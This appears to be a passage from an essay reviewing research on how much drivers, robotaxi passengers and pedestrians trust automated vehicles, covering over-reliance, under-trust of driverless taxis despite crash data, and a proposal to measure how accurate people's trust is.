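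Researchers call it disuse when people fail to use good automation, and misuse when they rely on automation beyond its abilities. Walker and colleagues argue that misuse is the more serious danger at lower levels of automation, where a human must correct the car's mistakes, and that disuse is the main risk for driverless taxis. *Trust, risk perception, and intention to use autonomous vehicles* summarises a 2018 experiment in which Körber and colleagues promoted trust in the automation and found that too much trust can worsen drivers' performance when they have to take over.

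Good experiences can also make drivers forget a system's limits. Walker and colleagues describe a study in which 15 people used adaptive cruise control ten times over two months. Trust rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth. Drivers tend to forget limitations they never encounter on the road, even if they have read about them in the manual.

Few drivers admit to extreme misuse. In *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars*, 1% of users said they rarely monitored the road and 1% said they slept while the car drove. People may under-report such behaviour, and even 1% would be many drivers if these features were common. In the same survey, people who reported more trust also said they used the automation more, but both measures were again self-reported.

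A passenger in a driverless taxi can't cause a crash by failing to watch the road, but still needs to know what to do in an emergency. During one of Deng and He's rides, the car drove abnormally slowly, and the researcher panicked and couldn't find an emergency button. The researcher eventually used a phone icon on the screen to reach a remote operator, who stopped the car. Too much trust can also endanger people outside the car. About a quarter of the Americans surveyed by Batur and Pendyala said they would cross the road more readily if the approaching car drove itself, because they trust such cars to stop for them.

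The public may well have too little trust in driverless taxis. Streetsblog SF's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) reports an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study that found 68% fewer crashes for Waymo than for human drivers, counting only crashes that police would normally attend. Los Angeles was one of the study's four cities, yet its residents rated AVs no safer from accidents than Uber. Some may have been thinking of how other drivers react to the cars, but the ratings still seem too low given that crash record.

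The models in the two trust surveys predict whether trust is high, not whether it is justified, so they can't detect mistakes of either kind. Someone who trusts a robotaxi with a good safety record and someone who would nap in a Level 2 car could both count as "high trust". A factor that predicts high trust might therefore predict good judgement in one group and dangerous overconfidence in another.

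Researchers could test this by asking questions that have a correct answer, such as how many crashes Waymo's cars would have in conditions where human drivers have 100. If the insurance institute's figure is right, the answer is about 32. A guess of 150 would be too pessimistic and a guess of 0 too optimistic, and a model could predict the size of each person's error. Eagerness to adopt technology, for instance, might make people less likely to be too pessimistic but more likely to be too optimistic, so it could predict trust well but accuracy badly.
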